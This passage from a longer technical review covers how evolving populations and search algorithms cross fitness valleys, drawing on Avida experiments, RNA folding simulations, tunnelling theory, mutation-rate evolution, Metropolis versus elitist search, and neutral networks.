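| Final mutation added, giving EQU | 26,140 | 282 | 7.3 |

The last step multiplied fitness by eight. EQU alone multiplies fitness by 32, so the organism evidently lost something worth a factor of 4 when it gained EQU. Covert also built the genotypes that the lineage had skipped, and the neutral mutation made no difference in any of them. In a genome that still had the faster copy loop, the mutation that completed EQU lowered fitness by 99 per cent, which is effectively lethal. A population that kept the faster copy loop therefore could not gain EQU through that mutation.

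When new harmful mutations were blocked, EQU evolved in all 20 populations started from the mutant with the slower loop and in none of the 20 started from the parent. Covert then ran 20 more populations from the parent with harmful mutations allowed. EQU evolved in 13 of them, all of which passed through a harmful step.

Nine of the 13 repeated the original route. Three took a route with three mutations. The first lowered fitness by only 5 per cent. The second would have cut fitness by more than half on its own, but was neutral once the first was present, and the third completed EQU. Undoing any of the three destroyed the function. So even this parent did not need the original harmful mutation, though it does seem to have needed a harmful mutation of some kind.

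The last of the 13 populations took a longer route. A harmful mutation lowered fitness by about 5 per cent, and a second mutation, which would have been lethal without the first, more than made up for the loss. Another mutation later overwrote the harmful one, and EQU appeared only after that. EQU still depended on the second mutation, so the harmful one had been a needed step, but a removal test on the finished organism would have missed this because the harmful mutation was already gone.

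Covert noticed that the shortest route was the most common, although it began with the largest loss of fitness. He took this as support for van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's (2000) theory that the length of a fitness valley matters more than its depth. Thirteen populations are weak evidence for that, and as Covert points out, the three-mutation route had another drawback, since taking its steps in a different order would have reduced fitness much more.

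This case also helps to reconcile the replays with the populations that reached the top without any harmful steps. Whether a population needs a harmful step depends on where it starts. A lineage starting from the original ancestor could reach high fitness without one if it avoided the faster copy loop or acquired a compatible form of it. Once selection had spread this version of the loop, none of 20 populations found a route to EQU using only beneficial and neutral mutations, so such routes were either absent or very hard to find.

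### Harmful steps taken when a level route was open

Only one of the 36 replays ended in a tie, with all 20 populations in each set evolving EQU. The parent in that replay was two mutations away from EQU. One of them lowered fitness by about 4 per cent if it came first. If the other came first, it was neutral, and adding the remaining mutation then produced EQU without lowering fitness.

Covert restarted 50 populations from this parent with all mutations allowed, and 49 evolved EQU. The neutral change came first in 21 of them and the harmful one came first in 19. The other nine took different routes, seven of which involved a harmful step. In total, 26 populations reached EQU through a harmful mutation and 23 did so without one. The mutation was essential, but the loss of fitness was avoidable because it came from the order in which the two mutations happened to occur. Someone who saw only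 one of the 26 lines of descent could miss this, because they would find a drop in fitness immediately before a large gain, and undoing the mutation would confirm that EQU depended on it.

The populations that evolved without neutral mutations provide more examples of harmful steps that were useful only in their circumstances. Covert examined the version that replaced every mutation with an effect below 1 per cent. On its lines of descent, 424 harmful mutations became beneficial and raised the lineage above its earlier fitness, compared with 106 in the controls. Of the 424, 247 survived to the end. He then replayed all 247 with neutral mutations allowed again and harmful ones blocked. Populations started from the mutant did significantly better than those started from its parent in 23 cases and significantly worse in 8. The harmful steps still gave an advantage overall, but only 9 per cent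 gave a significant advantage individually, compared with 31 per cent in the controls. Most had apparently been detours that a population with neutral mutations wouldn't have needed. The eight worse cases show that a mutation can become beneficial and spread through the population, yet still leave its descendants worse placed than the parent's would have been.

### How far the result depends on the mutation rate

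In the 2013 paper, Covert and colleagues also varied the mutation rate. Raising or lowering it substantially reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. The effect of lowering it is what one would expect from Barton and Zuidema's formula. The effect of raising it is less obvious, but frequent mutation may break new combinations almost as fast as it makes them.

They also let the organisms exchange parts of their genomes. Recombination could have removed the benefit of harmful mutations by separating them from the mutations that make them useful, but the benefit remained. This result matters for applying the work to sexual organisms, although it comes from the same digital system and rewards.

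A different simulation gives some evidence that the mutation rate matters. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 units long. RNA is a chain that folds back on itself, and a molecule's fitness depended on how closely and how stably it folded into a target shape. The molecules reproduced asexually for up to 5,000 generations. A model of molecular folding determined each mutation's effect, so the experimenters did not have to design a series of rewarded functions.

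Average final fitness rose as the mutation rate increased from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.32 mutations per molecule per generation, but collapsed at 0.95. The lines of descent in the fitter populations contained more harmful mutations, and harmful and beneficial mutations accumulated at nearly the same pace. At a rate of 0.32, about a fifth of the populations reached a fitness above 40 on a scale up to 100, while the rest ended at around 7 to 9.

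To see how harmful mutations could spread so often, Cowperthwaite and colleagues undid each one in its successive descendants, a method that Covert later extended. They counted a mutation as fixed once 95 per cent of the population carried it. More than half of the fixed mutations that started out harmful became beneficial as they spread. The rest spread by drift or hitchhiking. Only about one in 100,000 of all mutations became fixed, whether they started out harmful or beneficial.

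The RNA simulation shows that harmful mutations readily become beneficial in a system very unlike Avida, but not that the populations would have done worse without them. A higher mutation rate also supplies more beneficial mutations, which Cowperthwaite and colleagues give as part of the reason for the higher fitness. In his dissertation, Covert similarly argues that they identified a way for harmful mutations to spread but did not show that it affected the outcome of evolution. Showing this would have required banning harmful mutations, as he did.

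### Landscapes with adjustable interaction

The amount of interaction between sites should matter at least as much as the mutation rate, because without sign epistasis no harmful mutation can become beneficial. The amount of interaction is hard to adjust in Avida because it depends on how the programs work, so theorists often use *NK models* instead. A genotype has *N* sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and the variants at *K* other sites. With two variants per site, each contribution has 2^(*K*+1) possible values, which the experimenter draws at random. Fitness is the average of the *N* contributions.

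When *K* is 0, the sites do not interact and the landscape has a single peak. As *K* grows, a change at one site alters more fitness contributions, typically *K* + 1, and a change that improves one genotype is more likely to harm another. The landscape develops many peaks. When *K* reaches its maximum of *N* − 1, the fitness of a genotype is statistically independent of the fitness of its neighbours.

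Østman, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Impact of epistasis and pleiotropy on evolutionary adaptation*, let asexual populations evolve on such landscapes. At high mutation rates, they found more interacting pairs of mutations on the lines of descent than they expected by chance. Fitness was highest at intermediate values of *K*, because some interaction allowed for higher peaks but too much stalled adaptation. This suggests the benefit Covert measured could be larger or smaller on a landscape with a different amount of interaction. But an interacting pair on a line of descent may not have been needed. Covert likewise could not tell whether his 36 mutations were needed until he replayed them.

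Draghi and Plotkin found that in NK models, sign epistasis becomes more common among the mutations that spread late in adaptation. Early on, a population has many independent improvements available. Once it has used them up, further progress depends more on particular combinations of mutations. The copy-loop case fits this pattern, since the lineage had seven of the nine functions before it needed a harmful mutation. The pattern suggests that a ban on harmful mutations might have little effect in a short run but hinder adaptation more in a long one.

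Covert's genomes always had 50 instructions, so a lineage could not keep an old mechanism and build a new one in added space. This was possible in the 2003 work, where genomes could grow. With more room, a population might have kept the faster copy loop and gained EQU as well. The rewards also favoured crossing valleys, since a loss of 9 per cent led to an eightfold gain. When the far side of a valley is only slightly higher, a lineage that crosses it has a much smaller advantage over its rivals and is more often lost by chance.

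## How long it takes to cross a fitness valley

Covert's digital populations mutated often and had tens of thousands of generations to find harmful steps that later proved useful. Other populations have less time, fewer mutations or wider valleys. Population geneticists have worked out how the time needed to cross a valley depends on mutation rate and valley width in organisms that reproduce asexually, and computer scientists have done the same for some search algorithms.

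### Taking over first or staying rare

An asexual population that starts as ab can reach the fitter genotype AB through the intermediate Ab in two ways. In *sequential fixation*, drift carries Ab through the whole population before AB arises. In *stochastic tunnelling*, Ab stays rare, but a small lineage of Ab individuals acquires the second mutation before it dies out. AB then replaces ab, so the most common genotype changes directly from ab to AB.

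Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, studied tunnelling as part of the way cancer develops, with the cells of a tissue as the population. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, covered both routes, for populations of any size and valleys of any width. Their model for two mutations uses these symbols:

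| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | number of individuals, each with a single set of genes |
| μ₀ | rate of mutation from ab to Ab, per individual per generation |
| μ₁ | rate of mutation from Ab to AB |
| δ | fitness cost of Ab, so that ab has fitness 1 and Ab has 1 − δ |
| *s* | fitness gain of AB, which has fitness 1 + *s* |
| *p* | chance that a new Ab individual has AB descendants that go on to take over |

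(Barton and Zuidema's formula used *s* for the fitness lost through the first mutation, written δ here.) The model ignores mutations back to an earlier genotype and treats every mutation off the route as a dead end. It also assumes that *s* is small, but much larger than 1/*N*.

### The rate of tunnelling

New Ab lineages appear at a rate of *N*μ₀ per generation. If a fraction *p* of them succeed, the population tunnels at a rate of *N*μ₀*p*. The expected wait is then 1/(*N*μ₀*p*) generations, so calculating it is mainly a matter of finding *p*.

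Even an AB individual's lineage usually dies out by chance, because it starts with a single member. It survives with a probability of about *s*, its fitness advantage, so with an advantage of 1 per cent, about one new AB lineage in a hundred survives. Each Ab individual therefore has a chance of about μ₁*s* per generation of producing an AB lineage that lasts.

Suppose first that Ab is neutral. Most Ab lineages die out within a few generations. A lineage survives for *T* generations with a probability of about 1/*T*, and if it does, it has usually grown to about *T* individuals. About *T* individuals living for about *T* generations give *T*² opportunities for the second mutation. Success becomes likely once *T*² reaches 1/(μ₁*s*), which means that the lineage must last for about 1/√(μ₁*s*) generations. The chance of lasting that long is √(μ₁*s*), so

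*p* ≈ √(μ₁*s*)

If Ab is harmful, its lineage behaves in the same way until it reaches about 1/δ individuals. Beyond that size selection outweighs drift, and the lineage almost never grows much larger. It has a chance of about δ of getting that far, and if it does, it provides about 1/δ² opportunities, each of which succeeds with probability μ₁*s*. Multiplying these together gives

*p* ≈ δ × (1/δ²) × μ₁*s* = μ₁*s*/δ

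Weissman and colleagues also derived a formula that covers both cases and everything between them:

*p* ≈ (−δ + √(δ² + 4μ₁*s*)) / 2

It reduces to the neutral result when δ is much smaller than 2√(μ₁*s*) and to the harmful one when δ is much larger.

The formula for the wait holds if *N*μ₀ is well below 1, so that successful lineages rarely overlap, and if the population is large enough that a successful Ab lineage stays a small part of it. For a neutral Ab, this requires *N* to be well above 1/√(μ₁*s*). The formula leaves out the time the successful Ab lineage spends drifting, about 0.7/√(μ₁*s*) generations if it is neutral, and the time AB takes to become safely established, about 0.6/*s* generations.

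The numerical constants also depend on how a model handles reproduction. In Weissman and colleagues' model, each individual divides or dies at random times. The Wright–Fisher model replaces the whole population at once each generation, which makes reproduction less random, so a beneficial mutant survives with a probability of about 2*s* rather than the *s* in Weissman's model. *The rate of multi-step evolution in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations* (2011) derives tunnelling probabilities for both kinds of model. These differences change the results by a factor of about two at most, which matters little when the results range over many powers of ten.

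### Ten thousand generations or a million

In a population of a million, with both mutation rates at one in a million and an AB that is 1 per cent fitter than ab, one new Ab lineage appears per generation on average. If Ab is neutral, *p* is √(10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or one in 10,000, and the expected wait is about 10,000 generations. If Ab is 1 per cent less fit than ab, *p* falls to one in a million and the expected wait rises to about a million generations.

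Barton and Zuidema's formula leads to the same second figure. It predicts one AB mutant every 10,000 generations in this population, and one in a hundred of those survives.

In this example *N*μ₀ is exactly 1, which is at the edge of the formula's range, because Iwasa and colleagues assumed mutation rates that are small compared with 1/*N*. Weissman and colleagues found that their predictions agreed excellently with simulations elsewhere, but at this edge those for a neutral intermediate were accurate only to about 30 per cent. Adding the drifting time gives about 17,000 generations, and the formula they derived for larger populations gives about 12,500, so the estimate of 10,000 is somewhat low but of the right order. The estimate for the harmful intermediate hardly changes, because the same formula applies on both sides of the edge.

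A single mutation that was beneficial by itself, with the same 1 per cent advantage and the same mutation rate, would take about 100 generations to arise and survive. Needing a neutral step first therefore makes the wait 100 times longer in this population. If both mutations had to occur in the same newborn, the wait would be about 100 million generations, a million times longer than for the single mutation.

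A mutation that is harmful by the usual standard can still serve almost as well as a neutral one as an intermediate step. In a population of a million, drift would practically never fix a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.005 per cent. But a reduction that small lengthens the wait for tunnelling by less than a third, because a successful lineage usually acquires its second mutation before selection has had much effect on it.

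### Why middle-sized populations wait longest

Sequential fixation depends on population size in a different way. A single Ab individual takes over the population with probability

ρ = (*e*^δ − 1) / (*e*^(*N*δ) − 1)

The probability ρ that the descendants of a single Ab mutant take over the population is 1/*N* if the mutation is neutral. If the mutation is harmful, ρ falls almost exponentially once *N*δ is larger than 1. The expected wait is the time until an Ab mutant appears whose descendants will take over, 1/(*N*μ₀ρ), plus the time until AB arises among them and survives, 1/(*N*μ₁(*s* + δ)). The table uses the mutation rates and the value of *s* from the example above. It uses the faster route, or both routes where they are similarly fast.

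| Population size | Expected wait if Ab is neutral (generations) | Expected wait if Ab costs 1 per cent (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 700 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |

A larger population never waits longer when the intermediate is neutral, but when it is harmful, a population of 1,000 waits hundreds of times longer than one of 100 or a million. A population of 1,000 is too large for drift to fix Ab and too small to produce many Ab lineages that might tunnel. The figures for a population of 100 are rough, because a 1 per cent advantage is barely stronger than drift at that size and the population could lose AB after gaining it.

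These formulas also give some support to Wright's idea that large species explore best when they break up into small groups. If a million individuals lived in 10,000 isolated groups of 100, the first group would cross the valley after roughly 11,000 generations, because any one of the groups could be the first to cross. An undivided population of the same size would need about a million generations. The calculation doesn't include the spread of AB from the first group to the others, which would still have to happen.

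*Genomic epidemiological models describe pathogen evolution across fitness valleys* reports a comparable effect in simulated infections. When a pathogen passed through a long chain of hosts, the few individuals that started each new infection faced little competition, which helped the pathogen cross long, deep valleys. For short valleys, frequent transmission worked better because it kept the total pathogen population large and so supplied more mutations.

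### Valleys more than one step wide

A wider valley needs more mutations before fitness rises. Weissman and colleagues calculate the chance of success backwards, starting from the last intermediate. That intermediate succeeds with the probability already derived, which replaces *s* in the calculation for the intermediate before it. With three mutations and neutral intermediates, the double mutant succeeds once in 10,000 times, so the single mutant succeeds with probability √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴), or once in 100,000.

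The next table gives the expected wait in a population of a million, again with all mutation rates at one in a million and a final advantage of 1 per cent. In the last column, every intermediate is 1 per cent less fit than the starting genotype, so adding intermediates makes the valley wider but not deeper.

| Mutations needed | Neutral intermediates (generations) | Harmful intermediates (generations) |
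|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 4 | 300,000 | 100 trillion |

Each additional neutral step lengthens the wait by a smaller factor than the one before. A neutral lineage that drifts to a large size has time to accumulate several mutations, so most of the luck is needed at the start. This requires a large population, well above 100,000 individuals for three mutations. In smaller populations, some of the intermediates will fix by drift.

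Lineages carrying harmful mutations stay small, so they rarely gain the next mutation needed to cross the valley. Each additional step therefore multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is 10,000 here. Doubling the depth of the two-mutation valley would only double the wait. This agrees with van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's theory that a valley's length affects the crossing time more than its depth does.

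A population crosses a valley faster if several routes lead across. If any of 100 different second mutations would turn Ab into something fitter, a population with a harmful Ab crosses 100 times faster. With a neutral Ab, it crosses only about 10 times faster, because the chance of success grows with the square root of the number of possible second mutations. A neutral lineage that lasts long enough to acquire one particular second mutation gains little from having 99 alternatives.

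Weissman and colleagues argue that large populations may often take two-step routes even when a single mutation would raise fitness directly, because a genome has far more possible pairs of mutations than single ones. They cite evidence from the evolution of an influenza surface protein. But the argument depends on what fraction of pairs is beneficial, and they say almost nothing is known about that.

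### Small and large populations in Avida

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, varied population size in Avida from 10 to 10,000. They ran 100 populations of each size for 250,000 generations, starting from an organism with only the 15 instructions it needed to copy itself. To gain logic functions, a lineage generally had to lengthen its genome, but about 80 per cent of insertions into such short genomes were lethal, and most of the others reduced fitness by 10 to 90 per cent.

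The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions, and populations of about 50 evolved the shortest. The median number of logic functions evolved was four in populations of ten, zero in populations between ten and 1,000, and one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000.

The smallest populations appear successful partly because LaBar and Adami's statistics leave out 47 of the 100 populations of ten, which died out as their growing genomes accumulated harmful mutations. Counting these as having evolved no functions would have lowered the median nearly to the result of the worst survivors. Longer genomes also had more mutations per generation, which sped up evolution apart from any effect of drift.

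LaBar and Adami dealt with both problems by holding the mutation rate per genome at its starting value. None of the populations of ten individuals then died out, and their median was two functions, still higher than at any other population size. Drift helped these small populations only when insertions and deletions were equally common. When deletions were nine times as common, as they tend to be in bacteria, this advantage disappeared and only the largest populations had a median above zero.

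The smallest and largest populations did best, which resembles the pattern in the table for a harmful intermediate, but the large populations in Avida did not succeed by tunnelling. They usually lengthened their genomes through insertions that were immediately beneficial. Such insertions were rare, but large populations produced enough mutants to find them. Large populations still did well when LaBar and Adami inserted only blank instructions, which could not be beneficial until a later mutation changed them. The experiments did not test tunnelling directly, because populations could evolve around the valley.

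LaBar and Adami also describe a result from *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, where the higher peak did lie beyond a valley and middle-sized populations ended on lower peaks than small or large ones. LaBar and Adami add that frequent sexual recombination removes the advantage large populations have in crossing valleys, although exchanging parts of genomes did not remove the benefit of harmful mutations in Covert's experiments.

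Population size can also affect which valleys a population faces. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2017), 100 Avida populations of 100 organisms and 100 populations of 10,000 evolved for 100,000 generations. Mutations that reduced fitness by less than 5 per cent made up a median of 11 per cent of all possible single mutations in the genotypes from small populations, against 31 per cent in those from large ones. Small populations cannot stay on a peak with gentle slopes, because drift keeps fixing slightly harmful mutations. They remain on peaks where most harmful mutations reduce fitness too much for drift to fix them. The formulas assume a fixed valley, so they leave out this effect.

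### Mutation rates that selection sets too low

Under both tunnelling formulas, populations cross valleys faster when mutation rates are higher. If the rates of both mutations double, a two-mutation valley takes about a third as long to cross with a neutral intermediate and a quarter as long with a harmful one. But the formulas include only the mutations on the route, and a higher rate also causes more harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome, so a population should adapt fastest at some intermediate rate.

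Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, looked for that rate in Avida and then asked whether selection would find it. They tried 15 fixed rates, with 50 populations at each, and fitness after about 15,000 generations was highest at 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. (This figure belongs to their setup. The RNA populations of Cowperthwaite and colleagues collapsed at a much lower rate.)

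When each organism's mutation rate could change and pass to its offspring, the rates ended up far below the best rate, whether populations started well above it or well below it. In populations that started above, the rate fell past the best value, and their average log fitness finished at 4.6. Populations that started below finished at 1.2, and those held at the best rate finished at 14.5.

Clune and colleagues showed why in competition experiments between two kinds of organism that differed only in their mutation rates. One kind mutated at the best rate, and the other never mutated. The organisms that never mutated won all 50 contests within 40 generations, although they could never improve. They avoided the immediate harm from bad mutations, and their competitors didn't gain a beneficial mutation soon enough to make up for that harm.

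If waiting for beneficial mutations is the problem, wider valleys should make it worse. To test this, Clune and colleagues built a simpler landscape, in which fitness depended on how many copies of one instruction an organism had, and added valleys of different widths. With no valley or a narrow one, selection brought mutation rates close to the best value. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually to orders of magnitude below the best rate.

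They also tested the effect of removing the wait for a crossing. On the landscape with a valley three steps wide, they matched organisms with the best rate, 0.24, against organisms with a rate of 0.06. When all the organisms started on the lower peak, those with the best rate took over in 149 of 250 contests and lost 24, with the rest undecided after 300 generations. When one organism with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, its group took over in 242 contests and lost none.

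A low mutation rate also reinforces itself, because it lengthens the wait for the next beneficial mutation, which gives an even lower rate more time to spread. Selection alone can therefore remove a population's ability to cross wide valleys, even though each reduction in the mutation rate is immediately beneficial. A designer of a search algorithm can avoid this by holding the mutation rate constant or by changing the rule for accepting worse solutions.

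### Accepting worse solutions on purpose

Many search algorithms are *elitist*, which means they never discard the best solution found so far. The simplest evolutionary one, the (1+1) EA, keeps a single string of *n* zeros and ones. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. When the string is on a local peak, the algorithm can leave only by flipping, in a single round, all the bits needed to reach another string that scores at least as well.

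The *Metropolis algorithm*, which dates from 1953, can walk down instead. In the version used for comparison here, it flips one random bit and always accepts the result if the score does not fall. If the score falls by an amount Δ, it accepts the result with probability

*e*^(−αΔ)

α is the inverse of a setting called the temperature. When α is 1, the algorithm accepts a loss of 1 point 37 per cent of the time and a loss of 5 points less than 1 per cent of the time. A higher temperature makes it accept losses more often. *Simulated annealing*, introduced in 1983, follows the same rule but lowers the temperature during the run, so it accepts many losses at first and hardly any by the end. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) classifies both as non-elitist methods.

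*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares the (1+1) EA with Metropolis and with Strong Selection Weak Mutation, an algorithm taken from population genetics. Like the other two, Strong Selection Weak Mutation holds one string, which stands for a whole population with the same genotype. It accepts a mutation with the probability that the mutation would fix in a population of a chosen size, so it uses sequential fixation as a search algorithm. It can reject an improvement, just as a population can lose a beneficial mutation by chance.

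### When width matters and when depth does

Oliveto and colleagues built their valley along a path of strings, each differing from the next by one bit. The score falls steadily from *d*₁ to zero and then rises steadily to a higher peak, *d*₂. Strings off the path have a score of minus infinity, so an algorithm on the path never leaves it.

They proved that the (1+1) EA needs a number of evaluations proportional to

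*n*^ℓ*

where ℓ* is the number of steps from the starting peak to the first point that scores at least as well. The algorithm has to flip exactly those ℓ* bits in one round, which happens with a probability of about 1/*n*^ℓ*. The depth of the valley does not enter into it. For the two non-elitist algorithms, the time depends mainly on the depth. A Metropolis search reaches the bottom only by accepting a series of losses that add up to *d*₁, and the difficulty of this grows roughly as *e*^(α*d*₁).

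The table shows the expected numbers of evaluations for four small valleys, calculated from these rules with strings of 1,000 bits and α = 1.

| Scores along the path | Valley | (1+1) EA | Metropolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 4 | Narrow and shallow | 2.7 million | 41,000 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 4 | Wide and shallow | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 79,000 |
| 30, 0, 40 | Narrow and deep | 2.7 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 30, 20, 10, 0, 20, 40 | Wide and deep | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

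Widening the valley makes the (1+1) EA a billion times slower but at most doubles the time for Metropolis. Deepening it has no effect on the (1+1) EA but makes Metropolis hundreds of billions of times slower. For the wide valley in the table, the two algorithms take equally long when α*d*₁ is about 28. Metropolis is faster in shallower valleys and the (1+1) EA is faster in deeper ones. In general, Metropolis is faster when α*d*₁ is clearly less than (ℓ* − 1) × ln *n*.

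For Metropolis, a valley's depth matters only relative to the temperature, so raising the temperature tenfold would make the deep valleys as easy to cross as the shallow ones. This would do no harm on this artificial path, because even a search that ignored the scores along the path could not leave it. In most problems, a search that hot would abandon good solutions as readily as it found them. The proof by Oliveto and colleagues excludes such high temperatures by requiring the algorithm to accept a step up clearly more often than a step down of the same size. As a result, a wider valley still takes Metropolis longer, but each step down multiplies the time by a constant instead of by *n*.

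The biological formulas show the same contrast. In sequential fixation, the whole population moves down into the valley, and the wait grows almost exponentially with *N*δ, the population size multiplied by the valley's depth. Increasing the population size therefore acts like lowering the temperature in Metropolis. A large population that tunnels through harmful intermediates keeps most of its members on the old peak, much as an elitist algorithm keeps its best string. Its wait grows most steeply with the valley's width.

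The benefit of accepting fitness losses also depends on the shape of the problem. On Oliveto's path, a random bit flip is as likely to lead forwards as back. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) analyses a valley in which the target is a string of all ones. As the search gets closer, fewer zeros remain to flip, so most mutations lead away from the target. Strong Selection Weak Mutation had only a small advantage over the (1+1) EA on this valley. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Jansen and Wegener in which Metropolis and the (1+1) EA performed about equally.

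A landscape with many shallow valleys suits non-elitist search better. Oliveto and colleagues showed that both of their non-elitist algorithms can cross a long series of valleys efficiently, in a time that depends on the number and depth of the valleys. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) proves that a broad class of elitist algorithms that keep one string needs at least on the order of *n*³ evaluations on a problem with many local peaks. Metropolis is significantly faster on this problem.

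*How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) gives a more cautious view of non-elitist methods in general. It describes the results for non-elitist evolutionary algorithms as inconclusive and gives a case in which they helped only in a small range of conditions and with very careful settings. It also notes that an elitist algorithm can cross a valley faster, without accepting any losses, by occasionally flipping many more bits than usual or by raising its mutation rate after a long time without improvement.

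## Neutral changes and routes that avoid harmful steps

The time a population needs to cross a fitness valley matters only if there is no route around the valley. Many biologists suspect that there usually is a route, because a real genotype has thousands of neighbours, and the population needs only one fitter neighbour or a chain of equally fit genotypes that leads to a fitter one.

### Networks of equivalent genotypes

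Much of the evidence for such chains comes from computed RNA folding. RNA consists of four kinds of nucleotides, and pairing between some of the nucleotides in a molecule folds it into a structure. The nucleotide sequence is the genotype, and the structure is the *phenotype*, the form or function that a genotype produces. In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2008) studied RNA molecules 30 nucleotides long. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of this length but only about 45 million possible structures, so on average about 25 billion sequences share each structure.

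A *neutral network* is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift through such a network, changing its sequence almost completely without losing the structure. The networks vary greatly in size. In a random sample of a million RNA sequences, Wagner found the most common structure over 1,600 times as often as the rarest ones, but even a structure that turns up once in a million sequences probably has about 10¹² sequences. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, found that the networks of natural RNA molecules are not unusually small, so large networks are not limited to random sequences.

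But sequences with the same structure do not always form a single network. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) folded every possible chain of 12 nucleotides and found 57 structures, whose sequences formed 645 separate networks. A population on one of these networks can't reach the others by neutral steps alone.

Proteins tolerate many changes too. According to *Epistasis as a Determinant of the HIV-1 Protease's Robustness to Mutation*, 84 per cent of single mutants of one viral enzyme still worked, and so did 65 per cent of single mutants of a bacterial protein that regulates genes.

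### Ridges in many dimensions

Gavrilets counts neighbours to argue that ridges connect the peaks of a high-dimensional landscape. Suppose a fraction *p* of all genotypes, scattered at random, have roughly the same high fitness. If each genotype has *D* neighbours, a fit genotype has *pD* fit neighbours on average. When *pD* is well below 1, fit genotypes form small islands. When it rises above 1, chains of fit genotypes tend to branch faster than they die out, forming a network that extends through the whole space.

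With two sites and two variants at each, *D* is 2, and more than half of all genotypes would have to be fit. With a thousand sites, *D* is 1,000, and one fit genotype in a thousand is enough. The real landscape would then look more like a flat sheet full of holes than a mountain range, and a population could travel a long way without crossing a hole.

One of Østman and Adami's two objections is that fit genotypes may not be scattered at random. In NK models, high peaks cluster near other high peaks, and the number of peaks grew exponentially as they increased the number of sites from 21 to 30, with no sign that ridges were replacing them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an NK model draws its fitness contributions from a continuous range. Neighbouring genotypes with interacting sites therefore almost never have exactly the same fitness, which leaves little room for neutral ridges.

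The other objection is that a population may not use a neutral ridge even if one exists. Østman and Adami simulated populations of 100 individuals that could reach a target through two mutations, the first of which cut fitness by 30 per cent, or through four mutations along a neutral ridge. Unless mutations were very rare, the populations took the shorter route, through the fitness valley. A four-step ridge takes a long time to cross because drift moves a population backwards as readily as forwards. A ridge no longer than the valley would be faster, though. Neutral steps did help in Avida, where populations usually ended up less fit when Covert deprived them of those steps.

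### How robustness can help

A genotype is *robust* if most mutations leave its phenotype unchanged. Robustness seems bound to reduce *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful new variants, because fewer mutations produce a new phenotype. Wagner's paper tries to resolve this conflict by distinguishing the robustness of a sequence from that of a structure.

A sequence of 30 nucleotides has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one nucleotide. Wagner measured a sequence's robustness by how many of these neighbours kept its structure, and its evolvability by how many different new structures the rest produced. Robustness reduced the evolvability of individual sequences, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 75,000 sequences.

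For structures, he averaged robustness over 100 sequences from each of 25,000 neutral networks and estimated how many new structures bordered each network as a whole. Here the two were positively correlated, at 0.55. Robust structures tend to have large networks, and different parts of a network border different structures. Of all the new structures counted next to the 100 sequences, a median of 60 per cent were distinct, compared with the 1 per cent expected if every sequence had bordered the same ones. A population spread over a large network therefore has access to far more new structures than any one of its members.

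Some of this correlation comes from the way Wagner estimated evolvability. He could not search whole networks, so he multiplied the number of new structures in his sample by the structure's abundance, and abundant structures are also the robust ones. The variety among neighbourhoods is a more direct finding. Wagner also reports that a random walk finds a *particular* target structure no more easily from a robust starting structure than from a fragile one. Robustness widens the range of new structures within reach, but that range may not include the one that later matters.

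### When robustness hinders

Access to new phenotypes helps a population only after it has spread over its network. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when this makes adaptation faster. In their model, *N* individuals reproduce with mutation rate μ, and a fraction *q* of mutations are neutral, so *q* measures robustness. Each of the other mutations leads to one of *K* phenotypes that are one mutation away from the individual's genotype. These *K* are a random sample of *P* possible phenotypes, and each neutral mutation brings a new sample. At first all the alternatives are lethal. Then the environment changes and one of them becomes the fittest, and the model predicts how long it takes to appear.

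An individual is *adaptable* if the new phenotype is among its *K*, which has a probability of *K*/*P*. An adaptable parent produces it with probability μ(1 − *q*)/*K* per offspring. Multiplying the two gives the average rate per offspring:

μ(1 − *q*)/*P*

The rate does not depend on *K*, and robustness only lowers it. If *K* equals *P*, every individual is adaptable and robustness has no other effect. With 10,000 individuals, a mutation rate of one in a thousand and 100 phenotypes, the wait is about 10 generations when no mutations are neutral and about 100 when 90 per cent are.

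If *K* is 5, the average combines very different outcomes. With no neutral mutations, every survivor has the same genotype, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that all of them are adaptable and a 19 in 20 chance that none are, in which case the new phenotype can never appear. A little robustness lets the population hold many genotypes, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being adaptable, so it almost always contains some adaptable individuals. Too much robustness slows adaptation, because even adaptable individuals rarely produce a visible mutant. Adaptation is fastest at an intermediate *q*, which rises as *K*/*P* falls.

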